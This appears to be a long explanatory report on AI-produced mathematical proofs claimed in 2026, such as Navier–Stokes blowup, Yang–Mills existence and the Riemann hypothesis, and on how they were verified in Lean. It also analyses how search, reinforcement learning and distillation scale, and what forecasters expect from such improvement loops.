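In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of 1, most points have four neighbours at that distance, which makes about 2n pairs. Since 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², most points in a large grid have 16 others at a distance of √65, so shrinking the grid until that distance is 1 gives about 8n pairs. Erdős used larger and larger numbers in place of 65 to reach n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent slowly falls to zero as n grows, and he conjectured that any extra term must do so, whatever the arrangement.

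On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction arranges n points so that at least n^(1 + δ) pairs are at distance one, for some fixed δ > 0. Will Sawin of Princeton University then showed that δ can be 0.014. Erdős's grid is linked to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi with whole a and b, because a squared distance in the grid, such as 1² + 8², factors as (1 + 8i)(1 − 8i). The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems whose symmetries produce many more differences of length one. It used known theorems from algebraic number theory to show that such systems exist.

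A search that scores individual arrangements would have had little chance of finding this, because the advantage appears only in sets of points too large for a computer to store. The factor n^0.014 doesn't reach 2 until n is about 3 × 10^21.

Outside mathematicians checked the proof and explained it in a companion paper, but the claim that the model worked alone rests on OpenAI's word. OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoner that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem.

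Mathematicians disagreed about how original the proof was. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thought people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. The number theorist Arul Shankar credited current models with "original ingenious ideas". Bloom, who had exposed the false claim in 2025, helped write the companion paper. He asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem and answered with "a moderated yes". Later work supports him. By August, Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues had built on the result to disprove another well-known conjecture, on sums and products of real numbers.

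### A quick check in July and ten proofs in August

In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture is that whenever a system of polynomials changes all volumes by the same nonzero factor, another system of polynomials can undo it. Checking a counterexample only requires calculating that factor and finding two inputs with the same output. Fortune (2026) reported that other mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning.

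On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results by an early version of its model Astra. OpenAI writes in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that these problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Several of the results are limits or impossibility results, which AlphaEvolve was not set up to find. One lowers the upper bound on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space, and another shows that an approximation problem on grids, important for cryptography, is hard for any algorithm. The model found the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and it then wrote a Lean proof of each. OpenAI takes responsibility for their correctness and, unlike in May, names no outside reviewers.

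Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve. Ten successes in twelve attempts would mean something very different from ten in a thousand. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* proposes a fixed list of open problems because a list chosen beforehand also shows the failures.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to the motion of a fluid. If the density is constant, the main equation is

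∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the friction within the fluid) and f is an outside force such as stirring. The open question was whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite within a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. Clay's official description lists four statements, A to D, and a proof of any of them would win the prize. A proof of A or B would show that flows without an outside force stay smooth, while a proof of C or D would show that some flow breaks down, with a smooth outside force allowed.

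The outside force makes a blowup easier to construct, because a mathematician can write down a flow whose speed becomes infinite and use the equation to calculate the force that would produce it. That force normally becomes infinite too. In a valid answer, the growing terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity must cancel precisely enough that the force stays smooth.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the successful approach to the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They build a flow from infinitely many smooth layers, each finer than the last. The coarser layers amplify the next one exponentially until it takes over in time to amplify the layer after it (Tao, 2026). By 2023, the pair had used this approach to prove blowup in a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity,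 but their proof required a rough outside force.

Infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one. Suppose the force for layer k has a strength of 2^−k and ripples 2^k times per metre. The strengths add up to a finite total. But the steepness of each layer's ripples is roughly their strength times their number per metre. This product is the same for every layer, so the steepness of the total force may be infinite. To keep the total smooth, the strengths must shrink faster than any power of the number of ripples per metre grows. The missing step was to arrange this while still producing a blowup.

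Within about 12 hours of each other, two groups announced blowups with a smooth force. On 7 September, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published theirs for the Euler equations and two related systems. They had worked on this privately for most of a year with several language models. On 8 September, OpenAI announced one for the full Navier–Stokes equations. This result proves statements C and D.

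### How OpenAI's agents found the proof

OpenAI gives this account of the work in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The company had been training a new model since 28 August when, on 1 September, its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They set the unfinished model to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier questions. They ran many copies of the model as *agents*, which could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Different groups received different versions of each problem, so some tried to prove that Navier–Stokes flows stay smooth while others tried to prove that they break down.

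Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem, finding a blowup for the Euler equations without any outside force after about 50 hours of work. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution in their prompts, and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, researchers used Codex, the company's programming assistant, to collect each group's most useful insights and pass them on in new prompts. The group that eventually succeeded had received such prompts.

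During the work, OpenAI switched the agents to a newly available version of the model with more training. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents had started, a group of about 10,000 had a proof. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it. The agents working on Navier–Stokes, including some outside this group, produced about 130 billion tokens and 2.7 million messages.

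Most of this process was search. Each attempt could build on earlier ones through the messages, the Euler solution and the collected insights, without any change to the weights, much as AlphaEvolve gives its better programs back to a fixed language model. People also took part by choosing the versions of the problem, moving agents and passing on results. The rumour may also have helped by suggesting that a solution was within reach, as a similar hint had helped AlphaEvolve.

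It is harder to tell what training contributed. OpenAI credits its new model with a "step change in performance" but doesn't describe how it trained the model. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026), a paper on the version without a force, notes that the company's papers "describe no method". OpenAI also doesn't say whether the later version of the model had trained on anything the agents found. If it had, the run would be an example of the full loop on a single problem, as in AlphaProof and TTT-Discover. If it had only continued its general training, the agents received a better model partway through but the loop wasn't completed.

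The case is therefore strong evidence that a capable model with a large search can solve a famous open problem, but much weaker evidence about the loop of search and training. OpenAI has not reported how the earlier version of the model, or a version from before reinforcement learning, would have done with the same search.

The sources of the model's ideas are also partly unclear. According to Scientific American, Bubeck said the Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to that of Alpöge and Buckmaster, while the agents solved the Euler problem in a totally different way. Buckmaster asked whether the model had learned from drafts that he and Alpöge kept in Codex. OpenAI first said this was unlikely, but that it could not rule out that data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's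 prompts, including through training. Outsiders have only the company's word for this. But the agents could have learned the general method without the drafts, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published it and the agents could read a copy of the internet.

### Where the Lean code and the paper differ

OpenAI published both a 166-page paper and a Lean proof. Lean can confirm that the formal theorem is true, but not that the paper proves it in the same way, or at all. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the polynomial

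p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

GPT-6 Astra was given a faulty proof that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1, and was asked to write the argument in Lean. The proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it equals −1 at x = 0, while p(0) is 1. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Someone who knew only that the Lean version had passed might wrongly trust the original proof.

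The researchers found similar differences in the Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function in terms of m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker. The paper and the code also bound the effect of the pressure with different formulas and arguments.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true and that the paper still needs ordinary peer review, but they don't claim that the paper is wrong. Anders Hansen, who led the study, thinks the code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. In September, the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink had told Science News, in *AI may have solved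 one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the written proof.

If a developer trained a model on written proofs because their Lean versions had passed the checker, the model could learn from faulty arguments that were in the written proofs but not in the Lean versions.

Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Its rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted by mathematicians. Some experts may still object that the proof uses a loophole. As Scientific American explains, the proof solves the problem as written, but its method depends heavily on an outside force acting on the fluid, and many experts had in mind a fluid without one.

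### Hundreds of results in October

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts produced by a model that OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* identifies, through a link, as the one behind the Navier–Stokes proof. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and come from a test on about 4,000 problems. If each family answered one of these problems, the model would have produced publishable results on about 9% of them. This estimate is rough because OpenAI selected the results it considered significant, and some may be wrong.

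The most ambitious manuscripts contain a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximation algorithms, and a claimed solution to an operator algebra problem open since the 1940s. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, and that on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. An advisory group of mathematicians had helped plan the release but did not endorse the results.

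These manuscripts could reveal more about training than the Navier–Stokes proof does. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one agent answering one prompt, using on average about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. That is still a lot of search, but far less than 10,000 agents did in 88 hours. If the claim is right, much more of the ability must lie in the model's weights. But OpenAI did not publish the prompts, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT said that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Repeating the results still would not show how much the loop had added, because that requires comparing the model with the one that existed before the loop began.

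On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results, including a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The Kakeya conjecture concerns how small a set can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction, and mathematicians had proved it only up to three dimensions. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the widely held assumption that every algorithm for a standard logic problem takes exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI released the model's output for both results, and experts were only beginning to examine it at the end of October.

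### Yang–Mills theory

The third result concerns Yang–Mills theory, the equations behind the standard description of nuclear forces. The Millennium problem is to prove that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object and that it has a *mass gap*, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI claimed to have proved only that the theory exists. It gave its 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who published the Lean code, about a million lines long, and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They added that they did not claim to fully understand the written proof.

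*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* by Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), their statement of 25 November, is more critical. They explain that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the constructed theory is Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to write stronger tests, which the submission passed. A valid Lean proof was therefore not enough until experts had corrected what it had to prove. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. It released all the remaining material that day, much of it not yet assessed.

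Peter Woit of Columbia University argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the result does not solve even the first part of the problem. The proof relies on compactness. Proofs of this kind show that some sequence of increasingly accurate approximations to the theory settles down, but they may leave open whether other sequences lead to the same theory. Similarly, in the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, …, the odd terms settle on 0 and the even terms on 1. Woit quotes the official description of the prize problem, which excludes existence proofs that rely on compactness unless they also establish further properties such as the mass gap. The committee's tests show that the Lean theorem is about Yang–Mills theory, but they don't settle whether it meets the terms of the prize.

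### The Riemann hypothesis and fluids without a force

On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that all inputs at which the zeta function equals zero have a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If this is true, the number of primes below any given number stays as close as possible to a known estimate. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts had claimed only that no zero has a real part above 7/8.

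Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, but no conventional paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks. First, experts had already examined the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Second, dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Third, two independent programs confirmed that the code proves exactly this statement. Fourth, several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory is sound.

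Sutherland found that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The code also proves the hypothesis for the Dirichlet L-functions, a wider family, but not for all the functions to which mathematicians have extended it. On 22 November, Clay's website still listed the problem as unsolved. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said he was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct.

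Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster published a 79-page paper that claims a Navier–Stokes blowup without an outside force, which would remove the objection to OpenAI's result. Nobody could fully check the proof yet because it depends on a file of numerical data that the pair had not released, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

The table gives the status of each result on the latest date available. An empty cell means that no such check is known.

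| Result | Checked in Lean | Confirmed by outside experts | Rests on the claimant's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance problem (May) | | The proof | That the model worked alone |
| Ten results by Astra (August) | All ten | | That the model found every argument |
| Navier–Stokes with a force (September) | The theorem | That it answers the problem as written | How the agents found the proof |
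| 722 manuscripts (October) | About 42% of the main results | | The other results, and the use of single prompts |
| Kakeya conjecture and Exponential Time Hypothesis (October) | | | Both results |
| Yang–Mills existence (October) | The theorem | That it is about Yang–Mills theory | How the model found the proof |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | The theorem | That the formal statement is the right one | Who contributed what |
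| Navier–Stokes without a force (November) | | | The whole result |

### How much came from earlier human work

The unit distance result meets the definition of going beyond human knowledge, because experts checked the proof and nobody had found such a construction before. The Navier–Stokes blowup with a force very probably meets it too, since the theorem is new and Lean has confirmed it. In both cases, the model relied heavily on ideas people already had. Nearly all human mathematics does the same, so the results still count, but this reliance affects what one can expect on other problems.

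Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa devised the strategy used for Navier–Stokes. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote Clay's description of the problem, calls them the heroes of the story. The AI systems worked out how to get from a rough force to a smooth one. OpenAI's Euler result may have relied less on the two mathematicians' work, if Bubeck is right that the agents solved that problem by other means.

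For Yang–Mills, the model had even more to build on. Tadeusz Balaban developed the main techniques in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, told Mint that Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacle but was very complicated. "If there had been ten Balabans", Witten believes, they would have finished it by the 1990s. On this account, the problem needed skilled labour more than a new idea, and thousands of agents can supply that. Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist in Johannesburg, similarly says in Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* that the theory was known, a strategy existed, and a computer could check the answer line by line.

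The mass gap would be a harder test of originality. Witten calls OpenAI's existence proof a "very important milestone", but he sees no comparable starting point for the mass gap and guesses that a proof is "pretty far off". Woit looked through the released material in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* and found few of the new ideas he thinks the remaining questions need.

The Riemann proof might already contain such ideas. Tao said in a March interview, quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they expect a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Alpöge worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. By his account, he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler problem that he understood, and then Claude "far outpaced" him.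 According to Hindustan Times, he credits Claude with key steps, including finding the right length for a crucial chain of transformations. Because the proof was joint work, it can't show what Claude would have done without him.

Alessandro Maria Masullo may also have proved the hypothesis independently. He had written a 900-page draft of a different proof without AI and had shared his work with other mathematicians months earlier. They are still checking it. If the proof is correct, a person could prove the hypothesis without AI in 2026, although Claude and Alpöge's proof could still contain ideas that nobody had had before.

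Mathematicians disagree about the value of a proof that nobody understands. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release one. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, borrowing the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book. In Calegari's telling, Alpöge had found the volume with the proof and taken it off the shelf. The image also fits language models, which need training and search to find the few texts worth reading.

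Alpöge has not released the written argument he produced with Claude, which is more than 250,000 pages long. He admits that the Lean code "is full of garbage" and expects most of the argument to become unnecessary once someone finds a simpler proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft guide to the proof's methods. Until mathematicians have worked through the proof, they can't tell whether it contains the new mathematics that Tao expected or only combines known techniques at great length.

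## What improvement costs, when it stops, and what forecasters conclude

OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on the Navier–Stokes problem. Few problems are worth that much computation, so a forecast depends on how far training can reduce the need for search, what the training costs, and when more training stops helping. Board games provide the cleanest measurements.

### The exchange rate between training and search

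Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The 2,800 versions saved during training played each other about 700 million times. Until the programs approached perfect play, the best rating rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training computation. A program with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two thirds of games.

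Jones points out that a much simpler contest gives the same odds. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. With two draws against one, each of the three numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the player with two draws wins two times in three.

The same relationship held on every board, but each increase in board size multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. Over the six steps from 3×3 to 9×9, the computation grew more than 100,000-fold. Networks of a fixed size eventually stopped improving, and after that only larger networks raised the best rating.

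To compare training with search, Jones varied the number of positions a trained program could examine per move from 1 to 512. On the 9×9 board, a program with ten times as much training could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search, for example four positions per move instead of 60. Another tenfold increase in training would in theory reduce the search by a factor of 225 in total, but the program in this example could not go that far because it has to examine at least one position per move.

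Training uses compute once, while search uses it in every game. Suppose training takes 1,000 units of compute and search takes 15 units per game. Training ten times as much would take an extra 9,000 units and save 14 per game, so it would reduce total compute after about 640 games. For someone who needs to win only one game, adding search would take less compute than adding training.

Neumann and Gros later found a similar relationship between training computation and strength in Connect Four and Pentago (*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, 2024). These are all small games with exact rules, so the relationship may be quite different for language models.

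### Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning

Ord described a possible loop for language models in February 2025, but by November he was much less optimistic about reinforcement learning. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he argues that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more reasoning per answer.

He gets this figure from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. Both plot the model's score on the AIME competition against computation, on a scale where each step is a tenfold increase. With 100 times more reasoning per answer, the score rises from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times more reinforcement learning, it rises from about 33% to 66%. The second line is roughly half as steep, so the gain that takes 100 times more reasoning would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

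The figure of 10,000 is rounded. At 33 points per two tenfold increases in compute, a 60-point rise would take about 3.6 tenfold increases, or a factor of about 4,300. A later OpenAI graph covers the training of both o1 and o3, and shows a rise from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases. At that rate, 60 points would take a factor of about 7,400. Reinforcement learning appears to need a lot of compute on either estimate, though all these numbers come from one company's models on versions of one test.

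Ord finds some support for his rule in comparisons between models. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 needs about a third as many tokens to reach the same score, which is close to what the rule predicts. GPT-5 needs about a third as many tokens as o3 on two other tests, but OpenAI has not published how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received, so this comparison can't confirm the rule.

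He then estimates how much more reinforcement learning it would take to match the jump from one GPT generation to the next, which used about 100 times more pre-training. He equates this jump with about 1,000 times more reasoning, and therefore about a million times (1,000 squared) more reinforcement learning. He cites Jones and a 2023 estimate by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson for the factor of 1,000. But Jones's exchange rate gives a factor of only 225, which would mean about 50,000 times more reinforcement learning. The estimate is therefore very sensitive to the exchange rate, which nobody has measured well for language models.

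At first, companies could nevertheless improve their models through reinforcement learning with little extra computation, because they started with so little of it. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much computation on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). If reinforcement learning makes up 1% of training computation, a tenfold increase in it raises the total by only 9%. Once it matches pre-training, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025. Ord expected 10 or 100 times more reinforcement learning to bring perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability, after which further gains would require large increases in total computation.

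### How much of the gain comes from longer answers

A month earlier, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord had tried to separate two effects of reinforcement learning. It can make a model better at a given answer length, and it can teach the model to use longer answers well. He compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with an earlier Sonnet model that he assumed was its starting point.

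| Test | Gain at the same answer length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest problems in the MATH test | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Practice version of the AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had estimated that each effect accounted for about half the gain. They looked at Sonnet 3.7 with its hidden reasoning switched off, but the model still wrote about twice as much as the earlier one. Ord corrects for this extra length.

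Reinforcement learning contributed more than the table might suggest. On the MATH problems, the trained model made good use of reasoning up to 30 times as long, which the earlier model had not learned to do. In the loop of search and training, a gain at the same length makes the next round of search more effective without using more compute per attempt, while a gain that depends on 30 times as many tokens increases the compute needed for every later attempt, including those that developers use for training.

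Repeated search and training could still benefit from longer answers if developers managed to distil them into short ones, as Ord proposed in February. Sonnet 3.7 is only weak evidence about whether this would work, because ordinary reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and not necessarily shorter reasoning.

Some readers disputed Ord's premise that pre-training had stopped producing large gains. They pointed to GPT-4.5, which was much better at programming than GPT-4, and argued that better training data could keep pre-training useful. Ord replied that GPT-4 had been so far ahead of its predecessor that researchers needed new tests for it, whereas GPT-4.5 was not a comparable advance.

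### Do the curves level off?

Ord's straight lines can't continue forever, since no score can exceed 100%. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study where such curves flatten. They describe the success rate R after an amount of computation C with

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computation that achieves half the total gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. In one set of experiments, B was about 2. The model then achieves 50% of the total gain at C_mid, 80% at twice that computation, and 99% at ten times. Another tenfold increase would add less than 1% of the gain.

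The formula predicted some long runs well. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to a model's scores over the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and the scores over the next 50,000 closely followed the curve. The model had 8 billion weights, and its score was its success rate on 1,000 mathematics problems kept out of training.

But the ceiling depended on the training method. In one comparison, using more precise numbers in the last step of the model's calculation raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer answers and larger batches of problems also raised it. A much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, surpassed the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation. Some methods that looked better early in training had a lower ceiling, so a short comparison can favour the wrong method.

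The formula applies to one model trained repeatedly on a fixed set of about 52,000 problems. Improvement could continue beyond that ceiling if the loop kept finding new problems or moved to larger networks, much as the best rating in Hex kept rising with larger networks.

It can also be hard to tell early in a run whether a ceiling is near. For *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights for 200 steps, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics and programming. A straight line and a curve that levels off both fitted the results almost perfectly. They then continued to 350 steps, nearly doubling the computation. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off. They also note that in April 2026 Meta reported a straight-line rise in training scores for its Muse Spark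 model.

How much a model improves through reinforcement learning also depends on what it learned before. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured this with chess models of 5 million to 1 billion weights. They pre-trained the models on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models with more pre-training started reinforcement learning with higher scores and improved faster during it. A language model with 1 billion weights showed the same pattern in mathematics.

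A given amount of reinforcement learning probably doesn't replace a fixed amount of pre-training, because more of one makes the other more effective. For a chess model with 20 million weights, the best share of computation to spend on reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total computation grew, when measured by success on the first attempt. But for larger models, the share of puzzles solved within 16 attempts hardly rose with reinforcement learning, and more pre-training was often a better use of the same computation.

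### Why extra rounds stop helping

A training loop can run out of useful problems even when many remain unsolved. Suppose a model succeeds in 99% of attempts on 90% of its training problems, and in only 0.1% of attempts on the other 10%. If it makes a group of 16 attempts at each problem, only about 13% of the groups contain both successes and failures, and nearly all of those come from problems it has almost mastered. Under a pass-or-fail reward, the model learns nothing from the other groups. Khatri and colleagues found that leaving out groups with identical results, and dropping problems once the model solved them in at least 90% of attempts, both raised the performance level at which training plateaus.

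Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) found in *OptProver* that each round of expert iteration improved their model less than the one before. The model writes Lean proofs about optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best value of a quantity. It solved 32% of 400 test problems within 32 attempts before training, and 50% after two rounds. Most of the improvement came in the first round.

They think the remaining problems need longer proofs, which have more steps that can go wrong. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes a 10-step proof in 60% of attempts but a 40-step proof in only 13%. The same improvement in reliability therefore lets the model complete fewer additional proofs when the proofs are long, at least until the error rate per step becomes very small.

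Expert iteration had trained the model only on steps from successful proofs. Li, Nie and colleagues then also trained it to avoid steps that Lean accepted but that had not led to a proof within the search budget. This raised the share of problems solved within 32 attempts from 50% to 53.5%, and the share solved in one attempt from 28.75% to 36.25%.

Training the model directly on new human material, in this case formal versions of two textbooks, made it worse, apparently because the textbooks' style of proof differed from the model's. The model improved when the researchers also gave it a large library of theorems to prove by itself and trained it on the proofs it found.

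OptProver was a further-trained version of BFS-Prover-V2, whose own training had reached another kind of plateau. Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained BFS-Prover-V2 on about 3 million formal problems, with roughly 10 million tree searches per round. After many rounds, the model relied so heavily on certain styles of proof that it stopped finding others.

Cheng and colleagues measured a similar narrowing in their Qwen model. They sorted its answers to 240 questions by main idea. The starting model used an average of 3.24 different ideas per question, and the trained model used 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used an idea that didn't appear in the starting model's 16 answers to the same question. The trained model therefore doesn't just repeat the starting model's usual approaches, though the starting model might also have produced these ideas if it had been sampled more.

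When BFS-Prover-V2 stopped improving, Xin and colleagues had it solve all the old problems again, and it often produced shorter proofs. They discarded most of the proof steps to which it assigned very high or very low probability. They then took a general pre-trained model that had not been through expert iteration, trained it only on the remaining data, and resumed the loop. The new prover was worse at first but soon did better than the old one ever had.

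Restarting kept the best discoveries but removed some of the habits that came with them. The restart and the cleaner data were introduced at the same time, so the recovery doesn't show how much each contributed. The final system solved 95% of miniF2F, a test of mostly competition-level problems, but it also had a larger network and a second model that planned proofs.

The last obstacle is that search can add less accuracy in a round than training loses. If search raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 62%, but training the model to copy the improved answers loses three points, the model ends the round at 59%. More search can add more accuracy, but Jones found that the benefit of search also levels off for any given network.

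Small gains are also hard to detect. AlphaGo Zero starts generating its games with a new network only after that network wins more than 55% of 400 test games against the old one. A network that would win 51% of games in the long run passes this test only about 5% of the time. Training continues after a failed test, so small gains can still add up until a network passes.

### What forecasters expect from the loop

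The fastest forecasts assume that distillation keeps most of what search gains. If it kept the whole gain in Ord's February example, each round would be equivalent to a 25-fold increase in pre-training, and fewer than two rounds would match the 100-fold jump between GPT generations. Matching that jump would take about three rounds if each were equivalent to only a fivefold increase, and about 14 if each were equivalent to a 1.4-fold increase. At three months per round, that would take from about four months to three and a half years, even if the loop never plateaued.

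AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, relies on amplification and distillation for an important step. In it, a fictional company has many copies of its AI system spend a long time on difficult tasks, then trains a new model to get the same results quickly. Automatic tests check the programming tasks, and other models grade less clear-cut work. By March 2027, this method has helped produce a system that programs better than any human, at low cost.

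In the scenario, the company then uses many copies of this system for AI research and discovers better training methods about four times as fast. Most of the later acceleration comes from this automated research rather than from the loop itself. The loop could therefore work as described without leading to that acceleration, for instance if something other than a shortage of good programmers limited research.

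Sceptics expect either slow or narrow gains. Ord thinks companies will soon be unable to afford much more reinforcement learning, and that further progress will depend mainly on longer reasoning at deployment. Better results would then cost more every time someone used the model. The rapid loop he described in February would still be possible, but only if distillation worked much better than it seems to have for Sonnet 3.7.

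Experiments by Cheng and colleagues give some support to the expectation of narrow gains. The researchers trained a Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved in mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. If this also happens in larger models, mathematics scores could be of little use for forecasting progress elsewhere.

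### Comparing the forecasts with measured progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI reported that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. In its data up to September 2026, the best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024. The speedup roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. Since then, progress on the index has not clearly slowed, as it might have if reinforcement learning had stopped producing gains in late 2025. It has not accelerated either, as it might have if a loop of improvement were compounding rapidly.

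But the index can't confirm or refute either forecast about the loop. Between two releases, a company may change the pre-training data, the size of the network, the amount of reinforcement learning and the length of the answers. If the index rises 14 points in a year, the loop could account for 12 of them or only two. If the loop slowed down while pre-training improved, the yearly rise might stay the same. AI systems that help with research make the loop's effect even harder to isolate, because a better training method they discover raises the index just as another round of the loop would.
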